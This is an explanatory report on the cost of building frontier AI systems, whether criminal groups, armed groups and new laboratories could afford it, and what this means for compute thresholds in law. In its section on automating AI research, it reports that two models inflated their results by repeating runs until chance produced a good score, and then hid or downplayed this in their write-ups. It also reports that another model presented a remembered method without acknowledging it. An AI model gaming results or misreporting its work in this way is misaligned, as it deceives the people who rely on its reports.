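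Large fortunes also consist mostly of shares, which the owner can't sell all at once without lowering their price. Even Musk pays for AI mainly through companies that have other investors and lenders. SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company in February 2026, had $12.7 billion in AI capital spending in 2025, according to Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1*. It spent another $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and ended the quarter with $29.1 billion in debt, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*.

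The largest foundations have comparable sums. In 2025 Bill Gates announced that his foundation would spend about $200 billion over the next 20 years, an average of about $10 billion a year. That would cover several frontier training runs each year, but the foundation has promised the money to health, education and reducing poverty.

### Criminal organisations and armed groups

The income of criminal groups is known mainly from prosecutions. In May 2024 the US Justice Department charged the alleged leader of LockBit, a ransomware gang that had attacked more than 2,500 victims. According to the indictment, the gang had extorted at least $500 million in under five years, a little over $100 million a year. Most of that went to the affiliates who carried out the attacks. The leader received about a fifth, or just over $20 million a year, and paid for the gang's software and servers out of it.

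Drug traffickers take in much more, but estimates vary widely. In 2009 the Justice Department put the yearly wholesale proceeds of Mexican and Colombian organisations at $18 billion to $39 billion. A year later the RAND Corporation, a research institute, estimated that all Mexican groups together earned about $6.6 billion from exporting drugs to the United States. The two figures don't cover quite the same trade, but that explains only part of the gap. Both are gross revenue, which is split among several rival organisations that must use it to pay for drugs, transport, bribes and gunmen.

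The United Nations team that monitors sanctions reported in 2021, shortly before the Taliban took over Afghanistan, that estimates of the group's annual income ranged from $300 million to more than $1.6 billion. Researchers at King's College London estimated that Islamic State took in between $970 million and $1.89 billion in 2014, when it ruled large parts of Iraq and Syria. By 2016, after it lost much of that territory, its income had fallen to between $520 million and $870 million.

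Such a group spends most of its income on fighting and governing. One month's accounts from Islamic State's province of Deir ez-Zor, which the researcher Aymenn Jawad al-Tamimi published in 2015, show that 44% of spending went to fighters' pay and 20% to military bases. Much of the rest paid for police and public services.

If Islamic State could have spared a tenth of its 2014 income, it would have had $97 million to $189 million to spend. On paper, that would pay for a run like DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training and the experiments behind it, assuming MiniMax's ratio of total to final-run compute. It would cover at most a fifth of the cost of a $1 billion frontier run. The group would also get less for its money than a company would, because sanctions make it a crime for most suppliers to deal with it.

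Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) conclude in *Sovereign by necessity?* that countries without a leading AI developer can control how they run and deploy models, but can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. An armed group with the income of a small state would face the same costs and have fewer legal ways to pay them.

### How xAI reached the frontier

xAI is the best evidence that a group with enough money can build a frontier AI system. Musk founded it in March 2023 with 11 researchers, and its chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, had worked at Google DeepMind. The company released its first model, Grok 1, that November. By the end of 2024 it had raised more than $12 billion.

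It spent much of that on hardware. In 2024 xAI took 122 days to turn a disused factory in Memphis into a data centre called Colossus. The site had 100,000 GPUs when it came online in September 2024 and more than 200,000 by May 2025, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At the earlier estimate of about $31,000 per H100-equivalent, 200,000 chips and their data centre would cost about $6 billion, and they probably cost more at 2024 prices.

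xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, 28 months after the company was founded. According to its announcement, xAI used the 200,000-GPU cluster for reinforcement learning on a much larger scale than for Grok 3, having noticed that the smaller run's results kept improving with more compute. Around the same time, it raised another $10 billion in debt and equity (MacDailyNews, 2025). That brought the total to about $22 billion, some 45 times the estimated $490 million cost of the Grok 4 run, though xAI had not spent all of it by then.

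Grok 4 was a frontier model by most measures, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reports that it answered 25.4% of the questions in that very hard academic test without tools, and also mentions criticism of its coding.

xAI had advantages besides money. Musk could recruit from the leading laboratories, and in December 2023 he had Nvidia redirect 12,000 H100s meant for his car company, Tesla, to his social network, X, which later merged with xAI. He also testified in 2026 that xAI had partly used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. The company had more than 1,200 employees in 2025, although its largest division labelled training data.

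Staying at the frontier has been harder. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion in 2025, according to Morningstar. By the end of March 2026, all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left, and in May the company agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic.

### Laboratories founded since 2024

None of the well-funded laboratories founded since then has reached the frontier. The table gives FutureSearch's figures for four of them, with forecasts of each one's computing capacity at the end of 2028. The ranges run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Scores are on the current scale of the Artificial Analysis index, on which the fifth-best model scored 54 in October 2026.

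| Laboratory | Founded | Raised | Best released model | Capacity at end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About $8 billion | None | 0.29 GW (0.06–1.09) |
| Reflection AI | March 2024 | About $4.6 billion | Beam 1.0, 30 points | 0.12 GW (0.01–0.6) |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | Over $2 billion | Inkling, about 25 points | 0.9 GW (0.15–1.8) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | $1.1 billion | None | 0.16 GW (0.025–0.75) |

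Reflection released Beam 1.0 in October 2026, 31 months after its founding. xAI had Grok 4 by that age. Reflection rents its computing power from SpaceX for $150 million a month, and either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice. Reflection could pay this rent for about two and a half years if it still had all the money it has raised and spent it on nothing else.

Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, fell well short in its serious first attempt. Its model, Inkling, has 975 billion parameters but scored less than half as high as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did in the same year. Thinking Machines has the largest confirmed supply of hardware among the four, through an agreement with Nvidia to deploy at least a gigawatt of new systems starting in early 2027. The best test of what it can build will come after those systems are running.

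Outsiders can't judge Safe Superintelligence in the same way, because it deliberately releases nothing. It has about 50 employees, and Nvidia invested $5 billion in it in July 2026.

Ineffable Intelligence, founded by the former DeepMind researcher David Silver, raised Europe's largest seed round. Its only known computing contract is with Google Cloud, for "one of the largest clusters" of a new Nvidia-based system, but FutureSearch found no published size or price. In August, FutureSearch forecast 0.28 gigawatts for the end of 2028, but the October forecast in the table is lower, at 0.16.

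FutureSearch calculates that renting 100 megawatts costs $0.7 billion to $1 billion a year, so Ineffable's $1.1 billion would pay for roughly that much capacity for one year. At the same prices, 160 megawatts would cost $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion a year. Ineffable would need new investors, and FutureSearch expects it to have raised $4.5 billion in total by then.

With servers like those in Epoch AI's cost model, 0.16 gigawatts would power about 190,000 H100-equivalents, a sixth of what Anthropic used at the end of 2025. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, these chips could perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as much as the estimate for Grok 4. The 10th and 90th percentiles would give 8 × 10^25 and 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Newer chips will do more with the same power, but a laboratory needs much of its capacity for experiments. Ineffable isn't entirely private either, since the British government's Sovereign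 AI fund has invested in it.

FutureSearch's median dates for a frontier model are in 2031 or early 2032 for the first three laboratories and in October 2036 for Ineffable. These dates are very uncertain, and the range for Safe Superintelligence runs from November 2027 to July 2039. Ineffable's date is later partly because it wants systems to learn from their own experience rather than from human text, and progress of that kind might not appear on the usual tests for years.

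### Staff, chips and know-how

Money buys equipment more reliably than it buys experienced staff. Safe Superintelligence has $8 billion, but FutureSearch could confirm only two people there as former senior staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Reflection has grown from about 60 employees to 230 in a year, and FutureSearch expects it to recruit more such people than any other laboratory, with a median forecast of 14 by August 2027. A respectable start-up can offer valuable shares and a chance to work with famous colleagues, but a criminal or armed group would have to persuade people to risk prison when they could take very well-paid legal jobs instead.

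Getting chips takes relationships with suppliers as well as money. Safe Superintelligence's deal with Nvidia gives it priority access to the next generation of hardware, which the companies say will increase its computing power tenfold. In early 2026, ordinary customers had trouble renting even 64 H100s. A supplier that has to choose among customers will favour those that can sign multi-year contracts and show where their money comes from.

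Engineering know-how is harder to describe because much of it is knowing what to do when something goes wrong. With thousands of chips, some part of the cluster fails every few hours. The whole run may then stop, and engineers have to find the fault, replace the machine and restart from a saved copy of the model. Sometimes the prediction error suddenly rises even though every machine works, and engineers have to decide whether to wait, go back to an earlier copy or change the settings.

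Meta's papers on OPT-175B and Llama 3 show how much an organisation can improve at recovering from failures during training. When Meta trained OPT-175B on 992 A100s in 2021 and early 2022, hardware failures forced engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. The Llama 3 run in 2024 used 16,384 H100s and was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and engineers had to intervene substantially only three times. A newcomer can read both papers, but it still has to build and test such software on its own cluster.

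Judgement about data and post-training also makes a large difference. Apertus used slightly more pre-training compute than Kimi K2.5 is estimated to have used, but it was far weaker than K2.5, which came out a few months later. Skill doesn't explain the whole gap, because the Swiss team excluded text whose owners had objected to its use for AI training and didn't use the kind of large-scale reinforcement learning that Moonshot used.

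### What Aum Shinrikyo's failures show

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the early 1990s, is a well-known case among terrorism analysts of a rich group that could not turn money into technology. Its estimated net worth was about $1.5 billion in March 1995, according to the University of Pittsburgh. Its members included more than 300 scientists and engineers, according to Laser Wars' *A Japanese Doomsday Cult’s Secret Search for Laser Weapons*. Most of the recruits were young and inexperienced.

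Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed completely, as far as anyone knows. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that members produced an estimated 450 tonnes of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Mice exposed to it showed no ill effects. The cult sprayed it around Tokyo anyway, and nobody appears to have fallen ill. The cult later sprayed a vaccine strain of anthrax, which also harmed no one.

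Aum did better with chemical weapons than with biological weapons, and its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 12 people. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the cult, explained in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. The study, *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral work on viruses but had no practical experience with bacteria.

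Comparing the cult's wealth with its results exaggerates how little its money achieved. Bleek writes that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, not hundreds of millions. He also attributes the failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task. Members lost interest quickly, their leader changed priorities on a whim, and they avoided normal suppliers for fear of having their purchases traced. A more disciplined group might have done better, and one very strange cult is weak evidence about other groups.

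The comparison with AI holds best for staff. Aum had educated people in roughly the right field, but they lacked experience with the specific work. Programmers who had never run a large cluster would be in a similar position.

The comparison with Aum is weaker in other respects. Aum could not download a working sample, whereas an AI developer can download trained models and tested software. Training also gives quick feedback, because a falling prediction error shows within hours that a small run is working. But feedback helps only people who act on it, and Aum ignored the results of its tests on mice. Training a small model with published code is probably closer to Danzig's recipe, and a frontier run closer to his bacteria.

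### Whether AI systems can replace the missing experts

A group without experienced researchers could try to use AI models instead. The most direct test so far is in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October. Owen and Bye asked two models to invent a post-training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The two models had not seen the researchers' paper and had no internet access, but each could use 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, worth about $8,000 at October's H100 price.

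GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain when adjusted for how much it slowed training, and at most 35% without that adjustment. The ideas behind it seem to have come from existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Their notes show that they knew this was misleading, but Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A group without experts would have trouble noticing this, so it could waste months on methods that don't work.

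Newer models did better but had an easier task, because their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of the human method from memory, without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did models that were given the paper's text. For a small group, the failure to reproduce a published method matters more than the failure to invent a new one, since a follower mostly needs to make published methods work.

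Other tests support the same conclusion. In July 2026, agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, also tested GPT-5.6 Sol and concluded that the model does not make fully automated AI research possible, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

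AI models do much better when the goal is a number they can measure. According to The Decoder, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, on its own from a fairly vague prompt. Sol also rewrote some of the low-level software that runs OpenAI's models, and OpenAI credits this and related work with cutting its serving costs by 20%. Few human engineers have the skill for this kind of optimisation. But Sol did both jobs inside a company that already had the data, the software and experts to check the results.

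Build Fast with AI (2026), a vendor's blog, reports a similar success outside OpenAI. Fable 5 worked for up to eight days on a machine with eight GPUs, trying to train a small language model in fewer steps. It closed 82% of the gap between a basic method and a record that dozens of people had set over several months. Clark reports that, on a benchmark in which agents post-train small models, scores rose from 9.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for Opus 4.6 in about six months. At that pace, tests from the summer of 2026 may understate what the newest models can do.

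A group that relies on rented models also depends on the companies and governments that control them. Anthropic already limits Fable 5's help with building frontier models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the US government required licences in June 2026 before foreigners could use Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company withdrew them worldwide because it could not quickly identify its foreign users. A downloaded open-weight model avoids this dependence, but the best ones are some months behind the best rented models.

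## From cost estimates to conclusions about small groups

An argument about whether a small group could build a powerful AI system usually has four premises, though people rarely state them all:

1. A developer first reached some capability at a cost of C.
2. The cost of reaching that capability falls by a factor of r each year.
3. The group can spend B on a training run.
4. Money is the binding limit, so a group that can pay for the run can also carry it out.

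After t years the capability costs C ÷ r^t. The group can afford it once that cost has fallen to B, which takes

t = ln(C ÷ B) ÷ ln(r) years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose C is $2 billion, the top of the estimated range for Claude Mythos 5's training run. The table gives the wait for four budgets and three rates.

| Budget for the run | r = 2 | r = 3 | r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 11.0 years | 6.9 years | 2.5 years |
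| $10 million | 7.6 years | 4.8 years | 1.8 years |
| $100 million | 4.3 years | 2.7 years | 1.0 year |
| $1 billion | 1.0 year | 0.6 years | 0.2 years |

A group with a tenth of another's money must wait 3.3 years longer to afford the same system if costs halve each year, but only about nine months longer if they fall 20-fold a year. Differences in wealth between groups therefore matter much less when costs fall that fast.

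### Where the uncertainty lies

Of the three numbers, r matters most. With a threefold yearly fall (r = 3), the group with $10 million waits 4.8 years. If Mythos 5's run cost $0.5 billion, the low end of its range, the wait drops to 3.6 years. If the $10 million also has to pay for experiments, in the same proportion as at MiniMax, only $2.3 million is left for the run and the wait rises to 6.2 years. Raising r from 2 to 20 in the original case cuts the wait from 7.6 years to 1.8.

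Most published values of r come from benchmark scores over a year or two, but the formula may apply them for five years or more. Progress is also uneven. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the switch to the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, about as much as two years of ordinary progress.

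Because C and B are sums of money, r has to include changes in the price of computing. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold a year and hardware delivers 30% more compute per dollar each year, r is 3 × 1.3 = 3.9, and the group with $10 million waits 3.9 years. In a year like 2026, when the price of renting compute rose, r is lower than the gain from methods alone.

The falling cost of matching GPT-3 provides a rough check on the combined rate. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) reports that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a drop of about 3.2-fold a year.

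The fourth premise can't be varied in the same way because it isn't expressed as a number. A group with enough money may still fail if it lacks experienced staff or can't get chips, so the formula gives only the earliest date at which the group could train the model itself. A group can get the capability much sooner by downloading an open-weight model.

### Rising costs and a moving frontier

The formula measures the wait for a capability that already exists. Some people conclude from rising costs that only the richest organisations will ever build frontier systems, and the arithmetic supports them for the best systems of the day. Suppose that each year the leaders' largest training run becomes 2.4 times as expensive, as Cottier and colleagues found for models up to 2024, and everyone's efficiency triples. A group that always spends $10 million can then build roughly what the leaders had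 2.7 years ago, and it will fall about five months further behind every year.

A real follower could do worse, because leaders can keep their best methods secret. Being even slightly behind can also be a serious disadvantage. Pilz and colleagues give the example of algorithmic trading, where a slightly faster trader can profit at slower traders' expense. The record of the laboratories founded since 2024 also fits this view.

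But the leaders' spending can't grow 2.4-fold a year indefinitely. If it levelled off, the group's lag would eventually settle at 4.8 years. Spending is also an unreliable guide to capability, as Kimi K3's closeness to Claude Fable 5 suggests.

The bigger weakness is that this argument is about competition. A company that sells access to a general-purpose model has to keep up with its rivals, but a criminal group that wants one particular ability doesn't, so the relevant number is the cost of a fixed capability.

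### Capabilities that spread while leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue that efficiency gains can spread a capability widely (the access effect) while also helping the leaders stay ahead (the performance effect). In their illustration, large investors discover new capabilities first, followed by secondary actors, such as smaller AI companies, with substantial but lower budgets, and then by individuals, academics and small collectives. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls threefold each year, a group with $100 million would match a $2 billion leader's capability after 2.7 years, a group with $10 million after 4.8 years, and a group with $1 million after 6.9 years.

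The paper calls the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors the critical period. During that time, governments can learn from the leading developers which capabilities to expect, and developers can use their stronger models to build defences, for instance by finding and repairing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This chance to prepare is the strongest practical argument for watching the largest developers closely, even if everyone else eventually catches up.

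The model assumes that budgets stay constant, but they can change in favour of either the follower or the leader. If the group with $10 million doubled its budget every year, it would wait 3.0 years instead of 4.8. The model also assumes that groups use only AI models they trained themselves. This assumption fails whenever a developer publishes an AI model's weights, because the critical period for that model's capabilities then ends for anyone who can run it.

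A lead also matters less when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, and further improvement made little practical difference. If a harmful task has a similar ceiling, followers will reach it, and the leader's model will then be no better than theirs at that task. The leader could still run many more copies of its model for defence.

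Whether this would be enough depends on how hard it is to defend against the particular harm. Pilz and colleagues expect that in some fields, possibly including biology, defenders may not be able to prevent attacks even with better models and more computing power. A lead of several years gives defenders time to prepare, but that time is much less valuable if no good defence exists.

### A fixed level of danger

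For any r above 1, the formula gives a finite wait for every budget. If some level of capability is dangerous in itself, smaller and smaller groups will be able to reach it no matter how far ahead the leaders are. If costs fell 20-fold each year, a group with $1 million could afford a capability that initially cost $2 billion after two and a half years.

The most extreme case Pilz and colleagues consider is a model that nobody can control. The first developer to build one might recognise the danger and decide not to deploy it. But falling costs would let more and more groups build one, and a single careless group could be enough to cause the harm the first developer avoided.

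One objection is that the capability an attacker needs is not fixed. A model that can find the software flaws of 2026 will be less useful to an attacker in 2030 if defenders have spent four years repairing such flaws with better models. The attacker then needs a more capable system, and the formula should use that system's cost. This objection is much stronger for software, which developers can repair, than for harms without a good defence.

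Also, nobody knows what C is for a capability that no model has yet shown. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. Some abilities seem to appear abruptly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, reports that arithmetic scores in early versions of GPT-3 stayed near zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, then rose sharply. Critics attribute such jumps to tests that give no credit for nearly correct answers. The article replies that for many real tasks a nearly correct answer is worthless, so the jump matters even if the underlying improvement was smooth.

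### Harm from models below the frontier

All of this assumes that the dangerous capability is at or near the frontier. In *Small models, big threats*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Puri (2026) tested that assumption by estimating how much computing power it would take to cause various digital harms, such as fraud and disinformation. He used past cases to set the scale of each harm and considered only models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Consumer-grade hardware was enough for nearly all of the harms.

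He also looked at how quickly small models improve, using scores for more than 5,000 open models. The model size needed to average 35% on six benchmarks fell about tenfold in a year. The highest score in his data was 52%, so 35% was a middling score.

The tenfold fall is in the number of parameters, and training compute may have fallen much less. A model a tenth of the size takes just as much compute to train if its developer uses ten times as many tokens, and developers train small models on far more text than they used to. The result is therefore better evidence about the cost of running a capable model than about the cost of training one.

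For the harms in the study, the relevant cost is that of running the models. Anyone can download them already trained, so the group's training budget doesn't matter and there is no waiting time to calculate. Puri's estimates assume that small models are good enough for the job, which he says is not fully proven. He also warns that developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

The study takes its scale from past cases, so it can't show whether small models would be enough for harms that nobody has yet managed to cause. Puri accepts that limits on computing power would still restrict harms that grow with scale, such as mass surveillance. The cost of training near the frontier may still be a barrier to those harms, or to abilities that only the strongest models have.

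Narrow scientific models are another exception to the link between compute and capability. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. The cost of a general-purpose language model is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a specialised one.

Puri then asked whether governments could deal with small models by lowering compute limits. He measured the computing power needed for ordinary work such as spam detection, call transcription and protein research, and each example needed more than any of the harmful activities. Lowering the limits would therefore stop much legitimate research and business before it stopped the harms.

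### What thresholds cost to reach

Laws that apply only above a threshold of training compute rely on similar estimates. They are based on the assumptions that compute is some indication of risk and that its cost keeps most small developers below the threshold. The table lists the main examples and the cost of a training run at each threshold, at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilisation.

| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Rental cost | Status |
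|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 10^22 | $16,000 | Proposal |
| The same treaty, ban | 10^24 | $1.6 million | Proposal |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | $16 million | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | $160 million | Revoked in 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | 10^26, and a cost above $100 million | $160 million | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | $160 million | In force |

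The developer of a model above the EU AI Act's threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It can, however, argue that its model doesn't pose a systemic risk.

The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, explain why it is hard to say whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers build a more capable model with the same compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But they also let more small developers build powerful models, and a lower threshold would impose costly duties on many of them.

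If 10^25 FLOP was the right threshold in 2024 and the compute needed for a given capability has since fallen threefold a year, the equivalent threshold in 2026 would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which costs less than $2 million. That threshold would cover Apertus, the Swiss academic model, which took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. To keep up with the frontier, the threshold would have had to rise instead. Heim and Koessler put the 2024 frontier at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, and the estimate for Mythos 5 is 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

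Cheaper chips let more groups afford to train a model with 10^25 FLOP, but they don't change what such a model can do. Heim and Koessler therefore think the Act's reference to hardware efficiency may reflect a misunderstanding. They recommend using compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and basing most safety measures on the capabilities those models turn out to have.

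Their advice to count only pre-training is less sound now, because they reasoned that later training usually added about 1% to the total, and developers have since greatly expanded reinforcement learning. The EU counts all training that improves a model before release, including generating synthetic data. California's SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

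### Cost and revenue tests in California

SB 1047 was unusual in including a dollar threshold. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing when training began. In that version of the bill, a state agency would set the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million threshold would remain.

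At $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs well over the $100 million set by the bill's cost test. If hardware improved at its historical rate of 30% a year, the same run would cost less than that in under two years, and the bill would no longer cover it. The cost test would have exempted small developers automatically, but it would also have stopped covering a given capability once it became cheap enough. If costs fell threefold each year, a capability that cost $2 billion would cost less than $100 million after 2.7 years.

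Governor Gavin Newsom objected to both tests in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He wrote that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. Puri's results support him on digital harms, but they don't show that a compute threshold is useless for the risks it was meant to catch, which the largest models are likely to pose first.

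California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), keeps the 10^26 threshold but replaces the cost test with a revenue test. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, most duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Another California Assembly analysis records that legislators first set that figure at $100 million and raised it after opposition.

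Revenue is easy to check but is a poor measure of what a young laboratory can spend. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has raised about $8 billion without releasing a product. The law also defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, so many of the harms Puri studied would not meet the definition.

The California Legislature states in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary. According to a legislative bill analysis, the state's Department of Technology must advise the legislature on how to adjust the law's scope as technology changes.

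### A ban well below the frontier

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would set far lower limits because it is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to do so safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.

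The ban would have covered some models that already existed in 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft sets the limit slightly below the compute used to train such models, both to leave room for better algorithms and because it treats a limit that is too high as much more harmful than one that is too low. It describes its numbers as best guesses that need further study.

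Governments would also have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered and monitored facility. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take almost six years to perform 10^24 FLOP, so illegal runs of that size on unmonitored hardware would be impractically slow.

Algorithmic progress would weaken this protection every year. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the largest cluster that governments could safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year and fewer than two after two years. If the compute needed fell 20-fold a year, the limit would drop below one H100 within a year. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually be dangerous, and they doubt that governments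 could or should monitor them.

This is why the treaty would restrict research into better training methods as well as training runs. In the formula, limits on chips keep B small and limits on research keep r close to 1. The paper acknowledges that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments currently lack the political will for such a treaty. Its case for the treaty depends on the belief that superintelligence would be catastrophic, which a cost estimate can't establish.

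### How many models will pass fixed thresholds

A threshold that covers a handful of developers today may cover many more within a few years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts the total number of released models above several levels of training compute. The table gives the median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Training compute above | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
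|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 FLOP | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2 (0–5) | 27 (9–56) |

They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year and that developers would spend 30–40% of it on training models for release. They then divided that compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. When they applied the method to 2020–2023, every actual count fell within the 90% interval, though some of the intervals were wide. The data include only notable models, so the medians are probably too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier.

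Epoch AI used a different method and got a similar result. It projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. By 2030, those scenarios give 61 and 528, so the number of models a regulator would have to supervise by then is very uncertain.

These forecasts count models, and one company can release several in a year, so they don't show how many small groups will pass a threshold. The price of computing gives some indication. At $2 an hour, $10 million now buys about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If compute per dollar grows 30% a year, $10 million would buy slightly more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, enough to put a young start-up's training run over the EU's threshold.

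Kumar and Manning also considered thresholds that move with the frontier. Their median forecast is that a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. A regulator could plan for that number, but the threshold would rise with the largest run, so a given amount of compute would eventually fall below it. Mythos 5 took an estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would put the threshold today at 1.3 × 10^26. Kimi K3's pre-training probably took about 2 × 10^25, well below that.
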